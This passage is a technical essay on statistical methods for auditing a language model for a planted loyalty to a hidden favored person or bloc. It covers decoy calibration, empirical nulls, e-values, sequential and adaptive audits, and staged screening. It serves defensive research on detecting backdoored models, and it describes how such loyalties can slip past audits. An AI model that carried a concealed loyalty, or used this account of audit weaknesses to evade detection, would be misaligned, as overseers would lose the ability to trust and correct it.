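Counting flagged decoys is a weak check on a strict audit. At the Bonferroni cutoff, 240 decoys should produce 0.005 false flags on average, and even if the true rate were ten times higher, the auditor would almost certainly see none. The spread of the decoys' *z*-scores is more informative. With 240 decoys, the auditor can estimate the standard deviation to within about 5%, which is precise enough to detect a distribution that is 20% too wide. The decoys add about a tenth to the number of queries.

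### Calibrating against known innocents

Decoys can also supply the p-values directly. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, do this to find out which documents a developer used to train a model. They score each suspect document for signs that the model has seen it, then score *n* calibration documents known to be absent from the training data. The p-value is

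*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the suspect's) / (*n* + 1)

To apply this method to names, the auditor would replace the documents with candidates and the score with the gap. The method does not assume a normal distribution, but it does require exchangeability, meaning that swapping scores among the innocent candidates and the calibration names would not change the joint probabilities, even given the scores of the favored candidates. The auditor must also fix the scoring method before looking at the calibration scores. Under these conditions, Niu and colleagues prove that the p-values are valid and that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

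With *n* calibration names, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a search for one principal takes many queries. A Bonferroni cutoff of 0.05/2,400 requires 47,999 calibration names, or 29 million queries at 610 per name. Finding a bloc takes fewer calibration names. If 50 favored candidates all score above every calibration name, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% can flag them with only 479.

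If exchangeability holds only approximately, the bounds on the error rates rise by at most δ, which measures how far the real joint distribution of scores is from an exchangeable one. A δ of 1% matters little when the target is a false discovery rate of 10%. But with a cutoff of one in 48,000 per name, it would raise the guaranteed limit to about 1% per name. Niu and colleagues also tested the exchangeability condition on medical question-and-answer records. When they increased the share of long answers in the calibration set, the false discovery rate exceeded its 10% target in collections where 10% of the records came from the training data.

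### Are invented names fair controls for famous ones?

Fame could cause the same problem for names that length caused for those medical records. A model has read thousands of articles about a president and none about an invented person, so its responses probably vary more across famous names than across invented ones. Suppose the true gaps of invented names are all zero, while those of 500 famous but innocent candidates have a standard deviation of three points. With 610 queries per name, the decoys' *z*-scores will match the standard normal curve, but the audit will still flag between five and six of the famous candidates on average.

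Invented names can also change the model's behavior. It may reply by asking who the person is, or detect that the prompt is a test. Even an unfamiliar name is not neutral, since the audit of 2,412 names by Elbouanani and colleagues suggested that models judge obscure politicians by their first names.

An auditor also has to decide which tests belong together. Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, warns that the answer is not always "All the ones the investigator put on my desk." The auditor should at least compare heads of state with heads of state and small companies with small companies. Real names of similar fame, with no plausible link to the model's makers, are better controls for popularity than invented names. The auditor can't be certain that the model favors none of them, but including a favored name among the controls usually makes the test stricter, which reduces its power but doesn't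 cause false accusations.

Invented names are still useful for finding faults in the pipeline. If the audit flags a person who does not exist, something is wrong with the audit. But a clean result for invented people is only weak evidence that the audit works for famous ones.

### Fitting the curve to the candidates

With thousands of candidates, the auditor can use their scores to estimate how the scores of innocent candidates vary. Efron's empirical null is a normal curve fitted to the middle of the histogram of *z*-scores. The auditor recalculates every p-value using this curve's mean and standard deviation instead of zero and one. The method assumes that most of the scores near the center belong to innocent candidates, and Efron generally assumes that at least 90% of all cases are innocent.

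The choice of curve can reverse a conclusion. In the breast cancer data, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% flagged 107 genes with the textbook curve and none with the fitted one. In a study of HIV, the fitted curve was narrower than the textbook one, and using it raised the number of flagged genes from 22 to 180.

A fitted curve also helps the auditor judge whether a particular audit is likely to have more or fewer false discoveries than intended, because it reflects the width of that audit's histogram. Efron simulated 3,000 correlated tests, 2,700 of them innocent, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% with the textbook curve. The share of false discoveries averaged 9%, as intended, but it averaged 29% in the 5% of simulations with the widest histograms and 3% in the 5% with the narrowest.

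The results are less precise because the auditor now has to estimate the curve. In another of Efron's simulations, with 1,500 tests, the fitted standard deviation was typically off by about 3%. Underestimating it by that much would multiply the false accusation rate at the Bonferroni cutoff by about 1.7. *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null effects* also warns that a seemingly negligible error in the fitted curve can greatly change the results.

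The fitted curve also makes the principal harder to detect, because a gap has to stand out from ordinary differences in popularity as well as from chance. If ordinary gaps have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, reaching 80% power takes about 1,090 queries per candidate instead of 610. If that standard deviation is above two points, no number of queries is enough, because more queries reduce chance variation but not differences in popularity.

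### Auditing a clean model

Comparing the suspect model with a trusted one can remove the effects of popularity that both models share. The auditor can also test the audit itself by running it on the trusted model with the same names, templates, judge and cutoffs. Every candidate flagged there is a false alarm if the trusted model is clean and treats ordinary names much as the suspect model does.

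A false alarm rate measured this way applies only to the audit design used to measure it. Lamerton and Roger ran their hand-written prompts on three untampered models and, after checking the flagged responses by hand, found no loyal behavior at any level of auditor knowledge. But the smallest of these models looked loyal in 14 of 20 conversations with the automated auditor Petri.

A single audit of a clean model that raises no flags is weak evidence about the family-wise error rate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of audits falsely flag anyone, the auditor would need to audit the clean model 59 times without a single flag, which would take about 86 million queries. As with decoys, the spread of the clean model's *z*-scores is more informative than the number of flags.

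### One outlier or a large bloc

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the error rate of a whole list, but an accused person would want to know the probability that this particular accusation is false. Efron's local false discovery rate estimates it:

local false discovery rate at *z* = (expected number of innocent candidates near *z*) / (actual number of candidates near *z*)

In a study of prostate cancer, 17 of 6,033 genes had *z*-scores between 3.1 and 3.3, where about 2.7 would be expected by chance. Each of the 17 therefore has about a 16% probability of being a false lead. This estimate assumes that they were all equally likely in advance to be involved in the disease. If a gene's prior probability of being involved were 50% instead of a typical 10%, a 40% probability of being a false lead would fall to about 7%.

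The estimate works well for a large bloc. Suppose the model favors 600 of the 2,400 candidates by about five points, or 2.5 standard errors after 610 queries. About 44 candidates will have *z*-scores between 2.9 and 3.1, compared with about two expected by chance, which gives a local false discovery rate of 5%.

This method works badly when only one principal is favored. If the top candidate has a *z*-score of 4.1, chance would put 0.04 candidates between 4.0 and 4.2, and there is one, so the estimate is 4%. Halving the width of the interval would halve the estimate, so the estimate means little. If exactly one candidate is favored, by ten points, and all are equally likely in advance to be that candidate, the true probability that the top candidate is not the favored one is about 13%. Efron fits a smooth curve to the histogram instead of counting in intervals, but one name provides almost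 no information about the curve's tail. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) says that the method needs at least hundreds of cases, though they need not be independent. A search for one principal covers 2,400 names, but only one of them is favored.

Shrinkage has a similar problem. It improves a long list of estimates by pulling each toward the average, and it pulls harder when chance accounts for more of the spread:

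shrunken gap = average gap + (variance of true gaps / (variance of true gaps + squared standard error)) × (measured gap − average gap)

If ordinary gaps have a standard deviation of 1.3 points and the standard error is 2.0, the multiplier is about 0.3. Applying it makes most estimates more accurate, but it shrinks the principal's ten-point gap to about three points. The formula assumes that all true gaps come from one normal distribution, and a gap caused by a planted loyalty does not.

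A lone principal hardly affects the empirical null, because one name in 2,400 does not move the center of the histogram, but the bloc of 600 moves it noticeably. If the auditor fits the curve to the median and the spread of the middle half of the scores, the bloc raises the curve's mean from 0 to 0.41 and its standard deviation from 1 to 1.48. A typical member of the bloc then appears only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the local false discovery rate for scores between 2.9 and 3.1 rises from 5% to about 64%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10% would usually find nobody with this fitted curve, whereas it would find about 390 of the 600 with the correct one.

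No fitting method can avoid this in general. In *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, Roquain and Verzelen (2019) study *n* tests whose null distribution is a normal curve with unknown mean and variance. They prove that if the number of real effects is much larger than *n*/log *n*, no procedure can both control the false discovery rate and match the power Benjamini-Hochberg would have if the curve were known. With far fewer real effects than that, a robust fit followed by Benjamini-Hochberg does both on long lists. For 2,400 names, *n*/log *n* is about 308, though the theorem concerns very long lists and does not give an exact limit. Roquain and Verzelen consider the usual practice questionable once about 10% of the effects are real.

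An auditor who cares only about favoritism could fit the curve to the lower half of the histogram, which a favored bloc affects less. Earlier researchers proved that this works when all the real effects are positive. But a model that favors one country's officials may also disfavor that country's rivals, which would distort the lower half.

Decoys and clean models avoid the problem because the bloc doesn't contribute to their scores. If the candidates' histogram is much wider than that of well-matched decoys, the cause could be popularity or a bloc. Popularity should also widen the clean model's histogram, while a planted bloc should widen only the suspect model's.

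### The winner's curse

Even a correct accusation will usually exaggerate the gap. A candidate tops the list partly because of its true rate and partly because of luck, so its measured gap tends to be too large. This is the winner's curse. In the running example, the principal's true gap is ten points and the audit flags only candidates above the Bonferroni cutoff:

| Queries per candidate | Lowest measured gap that the audit flags | Chance of flagging the principal | Principal's average measured gap when flagged |
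|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.5 points | 2% | 22.3 points |
| 200 | 14.5 points | 10% | 16.2 points |
| 420 | 10.0 points | 50% | 11.9 points |
| 610 | 8.3 points | 80% | 10.7 points |

With 100 queries per candidate, the audit can flag the principal only if chance makes the measured gap at least twice the true gap. A small audit that finds a loyalty will therefore make it look stronger than a large audit would.

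Selection probably exaggerated an effect in one of Repantis and colleagues' benchmark analyses. Questions dense with names had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the others in the discovery set, but only five points lower in the holdout set. They say the smaller gap is consistent with such exaggeration, but it does not show that the true effect is zero.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "winner's curse", including the error in the chosen option's estimate and the regret at not having chosen the best option. An auditor about to name a candidate as the favored party needs to know the error in that candidate's estimate.

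Trying many prompts and reporting the best result inflates benchmark scores in the same way. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematics and law questions, using two automatic methods of searching for prompts. The best prompt's score exceeded the paper's reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the search method. To correct for this, the paper fixes a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits a separate set of questions in half. In each split, it uses one half to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure the weighted score.

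Luck explains only part of that excess. With the settings that Zhang and colleagues used, a prompt that scored ten points higher than another received only about 10% more weight, so their reference value is close to the shortlist's average, and the best prompt may really be better than that. An auditor can likewise separate choosing from measuring, but should not average over a shortlist, because the accusation concerns one candidate.

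The new measurement should also use new templates. In the example with 20 templates and 610 queries, differences between templates account for about 56% of the variance of a candidate's measured gap. If luck has inflated the gap by five points, on average about 2.8 of those points come from templates that happened to suit the candidate, and repeating the same templates would reproduce them. With about 1,070 new templates, each used once, the auditor can measure one candidate's gap to within three points with 95% confidence. The published estimate should come from these new responses alone, since averaging them with the original ones would bring back part of the inflation.

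## Looking at results as they arrive

In the designs so far, the auditor fixes the number of queries in advance and analyzes the results once, at the end. But because responses arrive one at a time, the auditor could drop the many candidates that look ordinary after only 50 queries, saving most of the 1.46 million queries. However, ordinary p-values are valid only if the auditor looks at the results once.

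### Checking the p-value after every query

Suppose the auditor keeps asking the model about one ordinary candidate, recalculates the p-value after every response, and flags the candidate the first time the p-value falls below 5%. If the auditor never stops, they are certain to flag the candidate falsely. Once there are 100 times as many responses as before, the old ones make up only 1% of the data, so the new p-value is almost independent of the old one and has nearly a fresh 5% chance of being significant. The auditor gets an unlimited number of these chances. This is usually called "sampling to a foregone conclusion" (Ramdas and Wang, *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, 2024).

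The error rate rises quickly even in studies of ordinary length. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) describes simulated surveys in which people choose between two invented politicians with randomly assigned attributes. Every choice was a coin flip, so no attribute had any effect. The researchers tested the effect of one attribute after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th, and the p-value fell below 5% at some point in about 35% of the simulations. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) describes the same problem in A/B tests, which companies use to compare two versions of a product, and calls p-values "wholly unreliable" when people make decisions while continuously monitoring the results.

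Even with the strict Bonferroni cutoff of one in 48,000, checking the results after 305 queries per candidate and again after 610 nearly doubles the expected number of false accusations, from 0.05 to almost 0.1. The check at 305 counts even if the auditor saw nothing striking, because a striking result would have ended the audit. The p-value therefore depends on what the auditor would have done if the data had been different.

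### Betting on the next answer

E-values let an auditor check results as they arrive and choose when to stop. After each response, the auditor updates a running measure of evidence called an e-process. Its value when the auditor stops is a valid e-value, provided the decision to stop uses only the results so far. E-values can also serve as weights for p-values.

The easiest way to understand an e-process is as a gambler's wealth. The auditor starts with one imaginary dollar per candidate and bets 20% of the current wealth that the model's next answer will be favorable. A favorable answer multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and an unfavorable one by 0.8. After *n* queries with *k* favorable answers,

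wealth = 1.2^*k* × 0.8^(*n* − *k*)

For an ordinary candidate, each answer is favorable half the time, so the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1. The game is fair, and no rule for when to quit can give the auditor an average final wealth above one dollar. This limits how often the wealth can become large. Suppose the auditor decides to quit on reaching $48,000. If that happened more than once in 48,000 games, the average final wealth would exceed one dollar, which is impossible in a fair game. In general,

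P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality. Because it bounds the probability of ever reaching the bar, the auditor can check after every query and continue for as long as they like. With 2,400 candidates and a bar of $48,000 for each, the probability of any false accusation is at most 5%, the same guarantee that the Bonferroni procedure gives for a single look.

The multipliers 1.2 and 0.8 are likelihood ratios. A favorable answer is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable for the principal as for an ordinary candidate, and an unfavorable one is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. If the principal's true rate is 60%, these bets make the wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run.

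The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test based on this ratio in the 1940s. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* illustrates it with a coin that lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time, the same rates as in the running example. With both error rates at 5%, the best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses. Wald's test stops when the ratio reaches 20 or falls to 0.05, which takes an average of 138 tosses for the fair coin and 139 for the biased one.

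### 190,000 queries instead of 1.46 million

We can estimate the audit's length from the logarithm of the wealth, which changes by a fixed average amount per query. For the principal, it grows by 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.0201. The logarithm of 48,000 is 10.78, so the principal reaches the bar after about 535 queries on average. For an ordinary candidate, the logarithm falls by about 0.0204 per query. If the auditor drops any candidate whose wealth falls to $0.20, an ordinary candidate lasts about 79 queries on average. The whole audit takes about 2,399 × 79 + 535, or 190,000 queries, compared with 1.46 million at 610 per candidate. The true total is a few percent higher, because wealth moves in steps and usually overshoots the level at which the auditor stops.

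Testing the principal takes almost as many queries as before, and one time in ten it takes more than about 840. Nearly all of the reduction in queries comes from ordinary candidates. The test drops half of them after about 50 queries, and only about 80 are left after 300.

Dropping candidates early creates a risk of dropping the principal. We can find its size by turning the bet around. For the principal, the reciprocal of the wealth is itself a fair game, since 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this reciprocal ever reaches five, which is when the wealth falls to $0.20, is at most one in five. A lower level makes a miss less likely but keeps ordinary candidates in the audit for longer:

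| Wealth at which the auditor drops a candidate | Highest chance of missing the principal | Average queries per ordinary candidate | Total queries | Total for a fixed design with the same power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | 20% | 79 | 190,000 | 1.46 million |
| $0.10 | 10% | 113 | 271,000 | 1.74 million |
| $0.05 | 5% | 147 | 353,000 | 1.98 million |
| $0.01 | 1% | 226 | 542,000 | 2.48 million |

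Dropping candidates makes false accusations slightly rarer. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold 1/α is stricter than necessary for an audit of finite length. In the example, every candidate still has almost 20 cents when it is dropped, which would otherwise have had a small chance of growing to $48,000. The real probability of a false accusation is therefore about 4% instead of 5%.

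### What the saving assumes

The calculation assumes that the auditor has guessed the gap correctly. If the principal's true rate is 65%, the same bets reach the threshold after about 267 queries. If it is 55%, the wealth has no upward trend, and the audit finds the principal about 13% of the time, compared with about 5% for the fixed design with 610 queries.

An auditor who is unsure of the gap can split the initial dollar among three sets of bets, designed for gaps of five, ten and 20 points, and add up the winnings. The combined game is still fair. In the worst case, only a third of the dollar is on the right bets, so that third has to grow three times as much, which takes about 55 more queries for a ten-point gap. Ordinary candidates also take longer to drop, because cautious bets lose money slowly.

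The bets must also be fair given everything the auditor has already seen, so each query about a candidate needs a new template. Suppose the auditor keeps repeating the same five templates, and each candidate's gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of ten points, as in the earlier example. About 13% of ordinary candidates, or about 310 names, will happen to average more than 55% on those five templates. Their wealth will tend to grow without limit unless the auditor has already dropped them. If the template changes with every query, one that happens to favor a candidate helps that candidate only once. About 1,000 templates would usually be enough, rather than 190,000, because the auditor can send each one with every name still in the audit.

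Real names seldom have a rate of exactly 50%, so the auditor may want to allow for gaps of up to five points. The multipliers then become 0.6/0.55 and 0.4/0.45, or about 1.09 and 0.89, which make the game fair at a rate of 55% and a losing one below it. The principal now needs about 2,100 queries on average, but a bet on a candidate at 50% loses money quickly, and the candidate is dropped after about 105. The total is about 250,000 queries. A fixed design with the same tolerance needs about 2,440 queries for every candidate, or 5.9 million. Allowing for a minimum gap therefore takes far fewer queries in a sequential audit, provided that most names are well below the minimum, since a candidate at exactly 55% would take about 310 queries to drop.

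### The price of being able to stop

An auditor who ends up using all 610 planned queries per candidate is less likely to detect favoritism by checking results as they arrive than by running a single ordinary test at the end. The principal's wealth reaches $48,000 at some point during those queries about 70% of the time, whereas the ordinary test has 80% power. The $48,000 threshold is strict because Ville's inequality has to cover every possible stopping time. A candidate whose wealth is $48,000 after exactly 610 queries has an ordinary p-value below one in 600,000.

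Intervals that remain valid under continuous monitoring can miss effects that ordinary ones detect. Molitor and colleagues showed this by reanalyzing a survey of 18,021 Europeans who chose between invented asylum seekers. With the full data, ordinary 95% confidence intervals excluded zero for 24 of the 27 effects, while the intervals valid under monitoring excluded zero for 20. But monitoring would have revealed the largest effects much sooner, after about 400 respondents for the applicant's reason for migrating and about 5,800 for Syrian origin.

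*Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out that Ville's inequality lets the auditor stop or continue the planned experiment, but does not by itself justify changing the experiment or the bets. An auditor who wants to change templates or test a new topic halfway through can stake the current wealth, but not its past peak, on the new bets. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* proves that the combined record is still a valid e-process. A second auditor can continue from the first one's results in the same way.

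### E-values for a whole list

A fixed bar of $48,000 suits a search for one principal. If the model may favor a whole bloc, the auditor can use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values, which Wang and Ramdas (2020) introduced in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. Their procedure, called e-BH, sorts the *m* e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which

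*k*-th largest e-value ≥ *m* / (*k* × α)

The procedure flags the top *k* candidates by e-value, and the e-value each one needs falls as *k* grows. With 2,400 candidates and a false discovery rate of 10%, a single candidate needs an e-value of 24,000, two need 12,000 each, and 50 need 480 each. A candidate with a ten-point gap reaches 480 after about 307 queries on average.

The procedure works however the candidates' results are related, and *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives a short proof. If the audit flags *R* candidates, each has an e-value of at least *m*/(*R*α), so 1/*R* is at most α/*m* times that e-value. Each innocent candidate flagged adds 1/*R* to the share of false accusations, and therefore at most α/*m* times its own e-value. An innocent candidate's e-value averages at most one, and there are at most *m* innocent candidates, so the expected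 share is at most α. This last step holds under any dependence because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

This is valuable in a name-swap audit, where all the candidates share templates and comparison names. To get the same guarantee from p-values, the auditor would need the much stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli correction.

The procedure loses power because its proof counts every innocent candidate's e-value toward the error rate, though nearly all of those e-values are far too small to be flagged. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the procedure's actual false discovery rate is often much lower than the target, which reduces its power, and proposes a way to recover some of that power. When an auditor can calculate accurate p-values and plans to look only once, the original Benjamini-Hochberg procedure will usually make more discoveries.

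When an auditor monitors a list rather than one candidate, e-BH can lose findings as data arrive, as Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025) show in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*. With two candidates and a 10% false discovery rate, e-BH flags one alone if its e-value reaches 20, or both if each reaches 10. Suppose candidate A has an e-value of 15 and B has 8, so neither is flagged. After more queries, A falls to 8 and B rises to 15, and still neither is flagged. If the auditor had stopped querying A at 15, both would now be flagged.

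e-BH no longer guarantees its false discovery rate when it is applied to each candidate's highest e-value so far. Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed a case in which doing this raises the rate to about 1.08 times its target. Their remedy shrinks each peak by a formula before applying e-BH. They suggest two formulas, and for a lone principal at a bar of 24,000, the one that needs fewer queries raises the average number from about 500 to about 770. A search for one principal can avoid these extra queries by using a fixed bar for each candidate, because Ville's inequality already covers the peak.

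A second problem arises when the auditor looks at all the candidates together to decide when to stop the whole audit. For example, an auditor might test candidate A on 500 templates and then send the same templates, in the same order, with candidate B. The model's answers for A show which templates tend to get a yes. If the auditor stops just before a run of templates that rarely get a yes, B's e-value will be too high on average, even though every bet looked fair when the auditor considered B alone. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that stopping is safe if each new set of responses depends on earlier ones only through the choice of prompt. A language model that processes every query separately should meet this condition, as long as the auditor sends each new template with all the names at once and nobody changes the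 model.

### Two null hypotheses for an adaptive audit

Auditors often choose their next prompt based on the last few answers, and stop when they have seen enough. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, ask what such an audit can establish. They look for failure modes, types of input where a system's average score is below a set threshold. To exclude tiny groups, they count only types that make up at least a certain share of all inputs (5% in their experiments).

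The audit tests two null hypotheses at once. The model's null hypothesis is that the model has no failure modes, and rejecting it shows that the model has at least one. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within *m* observations and keep sampling from failure modes after that. Rejecting this hypothesis means that the model has passed this particular audit.

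In each round, the auditor picks a type of input, samples a case and scores the response. A low score raises the e-process against the model's null hypothesis. The simplest version multiplies the evidence by a likelihood ratio, like the 1.2 and 0.8 above. A more flexible version estimates the failure rate from earlier rounds and uses it to adjust the bets. Another divides the initial stake among bets that start at different times, since an auditor may need a while to find the inputs the model handles badly.

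The e-process against the auditor's null hypothesis starts only after *m* observations. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because the auditor could still find a failure mode within the budget. The audit ends when either e-process reaches 20, for an error rate of 5%. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing because their null hypotheses can't both be true.

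The researchers tried this on 448 difficult science questions, with simulated answers. The threshold was 85%, and in the most severe case accuracy was 25% to 40% in chemistry and at least 85% in biology and physics. Adaptive auditors found the problem more often than auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 observations. A second experiment used a real system that extracts social information from clinical notes. There, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the categories where the system was least accurate.

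These sample sizes are small because the failures were large. In the running example, a ten-point gap takes about 149 queries to reach a bar of 20, even if the auditor has only one suspect. A bar of 20 is also too low for naming someone after a long search. Rejecting the model's null hypothesis shows that a failure mode exists somewhere, and Zhou and colleagues note that their test doesn't have to identify the worst group. To name a principal, an auditor still needs a separate e-process for each candidate and the bar of 48,000.

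Their results show that a system can pass a statistically valid audit and still have a failure mode. The auditors with fixed sampling plans often missed the chemistry problem and passed the systems. Those passes were correct because they meant only that the auditor's own strategy would not find a failure mode. A pass means that the system has no failure modes only if the strategy is certain to find any that exist, given enough time, and the budget is very large. In Lamerton and Roger's study, the auditors who did not know the principal missed every planted loyalty, yet they could have issued a statistically valid pass for each model.

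### One average or separate results

An auditor who monitors several languages or tasks has to decide whether to combine their results. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares pooled and stratified designs using confidence sequences, which are confidence intervals that stay valid however often the auditor checks the results. A pooled design tracks a single weighted average, such as a candidate's gap across all languages weighted by use, while a stratified design keeps a separate confidence sequence for each group, or stratum.

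If an auditor calculates the interval for the overall average by combining separate intervals for *J* equally important strata, it is at least √*J* times as wide as a pooled interval, so reaching a conclusion takes at least about *J* times as many queries. An audit of four tasks in three languages has 12 strata, so reporting every combination as well as the average could increase the number of queries from 190,000 to more than two million. Hait recommends this approach only when the separate results are needed, and cites sharper ways to combine strata when they are not.

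One pooled average is enough to claim that the model favors a candidate overall, but an auditor who suspects a loyalty in only one language needs separate results for each language.

As an intermediate option, the auditor can try to show that the model favors a candidate under every plausible mix of tasks, so that nobody can attribute the result to the choice of weights. Hait points out that the auditor can test each mix at the full 5% level without correction, because the claim requires every test to succeed. If the claim is false, the model shows no favoritism under at least one mix, and the chance of wrongly passing that mix is at most 5%.

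### When the model changes during the audit

If the provider updates the model during an alphabetical audit, the change can look like favoritism toward the names that come later. For example, an update halfway through the list that raises everyone's favorable rate from 50% to 60% would push about 80% of the 1,200 remaining candidates over the threshold, producing nearly 1,000 false findings of favoritism.

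Interleaving prevents this. In each round, the auditor sends one new template with all the remaining names, in random order, so an update affects every candidate at the same stage. The auditor also includes 100 comparison names in every round and bets on the difference between the candidate and their average:

multiplier = 1 + 0.4 × (candidate's answer − average answer for the comparison names)

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0. When half of the comparison names get a yes, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8, as before. After the update, when 60% get a yes, the multipliers become 1.16 and 0.76. The game is still fair for an ordinary candidate, because 0.6 × 1.16 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 1. The auditor no longer needs to know the ordinary rate in advance, and templates that are generous or harsh to everyone aren't a problem either. The comparison names add 50,000 to 100,000 queries, and the total stays below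 300,000.

The bets remain valid if the model changes, as long as an innocent candidate has no advantage in any round. Wang and Ramdas give the example of financial traders who keep changing their strategies. Regardless of how the strategies or the market changed, the product of a trader's monthly returns is a valid e-value for the null hypothesis that the trader has no skill, meaning no expected profit in any month given what happened before.

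Power is harder to protect than validity, because the auditor may already have dropped the principal before an update introduces the loyalty. Starting again with all 2,400 names takes about 190,000 more queries, and the auditor has to split the error rate among the attempts. Alternatively, the auditor can divide each candidate's initial dollar among ten possible starting dates, as Zhou and colleagues do in their third type of bet. The bet on a loyalty that begins on one of those dates then starts with ten cents, and takes about 114 more queries to reach the threshold than it would starting with a full dollar.

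Interleaving also can't help if an update changes the model's treatment of one innocent name. New training data might include admiring coverage of a statesman who has just ended a war, making the model's answers about him more favorable while its answers about the comparison names stay the same. If a flagged candidate's winnings all date from after an update, the auditor should run the same templates on the old version, if it is still available, and on another company's recent model. A similar shift in the other company's model would suggest that the news caused the change, rather than a planted loyalty.

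## Concentrating queries on suspicious candidates

An audit that treats every name alike uses 610 queries on each, even though many look ordinary after the first hundred. Betting on each answer as it arrives cut the total from 1.46 million queries to about 190,000, but the auditor had to keep 2,400 running scores and guess the size of the gap. A simpler plan with two batches of queries and ordinary p-values achieves much of the same reduction.

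### A screen and a retest

In the first batch, the auditor sends about 210 queries for each of the 2,400 candidates and keeps those whose result is significant at the 5% level. The principal has about an 89.5% chance of passing this screen, and about 120 innocent candidates also pass by chance. In the second batch, the auditor sends about 528 new queries for each of the 121 remaining candidates and applies a Bonferroni correction for 121 tests, which puts the cutoff at 3.34 standard errors. The principal has an 89.5% chance of passing this test too, so the overall power is 0.895 × 0.895, or 80%.

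| Design | Candidates | Queries per candidate | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 2,400 | 210 | 504,000 |
| Retest | 121 | 528 | 64,000 |
| Screen and retest together | | | 568,000 |
| Equal allocation | 2,400 | 610 | 1.46 million |

The screen can be lenient because a false alarm there uses only 528 more queries and harms nobody. The screen also accounts for 89% of the queries, so the design that needs the fewest queries has a weaker screen and a stronger retest. With 143 queries per candidate and a 7% significance level, the screen has 82% power and passes about 169 candidates. Retesting each of them with 730 queries keeps overall power at 80%, and the whole design uses about 467,000 queries.

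### Why the retest needs new responses

The auditor may correct for 121 tests instead of 2,400 only if the second batch is independent of the first. If the auditor instead retests the survivors on the same 210 responses used to screen them, any innocent candidate more than 3.34 standard errors above average will be falsely accused, because it has already passed the screen. About one of the 2,399 innocent candidates will be that far above average, so the expected number of false accusations is about one instead of 0.05, and the probability of at least one is about 63%. Pooling the old responses with the 528 new ones lowers that probability only to about 46%.

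Pooling the two batches is valid if the auditor keeps the cutoff for all 2,400 candidates, 4.10 standard errors. The screen can then remove names that the full audit might have flagged, but it can't add false accusations. Pooling takes about 460 new queries per survivor instead of 528, which lowers the total only slightly, to about 560,000. Because of the winner's curse, the auditor should still report only the gap measured in the second batch, which should use new templates.

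### Halving the list

If two stages are better than one, more stages may be better still. Haupt, Castro and Nowak (2010), in *Distilled Sensing*, analyze a method that repeats a very crude screen:

1. Spend part of the budget on a rough measurement of every candidate.
2. Discard everyone who scores at or below the ordinary rate, which is 50% in the example.
3. Measure the remaining candidates with new queries, and repeat.

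An innocent candidate scores above the ordinary rate about half the time, so each round removes about half of the innocent candidates. The principal usually remains, because a candidate with a true rate of 60% will probably score above 50% even in a rough measurement. As long as each round's budget is more than half of the previous round's, the number of queries per remaining candidate goes up.

For 2,400 candidates, the formula that Haupt and colleagues use gives five rounds. The query numbers below are one possible choice, with a Bonferroni test in the last round:

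| Round | Candidates left | Queries per candidate | Total queries | Chance of losing the principal in this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 50 | 120,000 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 75 | 90,000 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 600 | 110 | 66,000 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 300 | 165 | 50,000 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 150 | 590 | 89,000 | 7.3% |

The total is about 414,000 queries for the same 80% power.

The theoretical gain from concentrating queries grows with the number of candidates. With equal allocation, the smallest gap the auditor can reliably find grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Haupt and colleagues prove that with distilled sensing, a gap above a fixed size is enough to detect that someone is favored. To identify the favored candidates, the gap has to grow with the number of candidates, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. *Adaptive sensing performance lower bounds for sparse signal detection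 and support estimation* (2012) shows that no adaptive method can do much better at detection.

These proofs assume that the number of favored candidates grows with the length of the list. Losing 8% of a large favored bloc in the first round has little effect on the audit, but if the model favors only one principal, the same loss rate means an 8% chance that the audit fails.

### Choosing one name at a time

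Distilled sensing never goes back to a discarded name. Bandit algorithms can. They take their name from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits": a gambler facing many machines has to divide coins between the machines that have paid well and those that are still unfamiliar. Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, use this idea to search for all the candidates above a known baseline. In an audit, their algorithm works as follows:

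1. Query every candidate once.
2. Calculate each candidate's favorable rate and a margin of error that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, so that the auditor can check it after every query.
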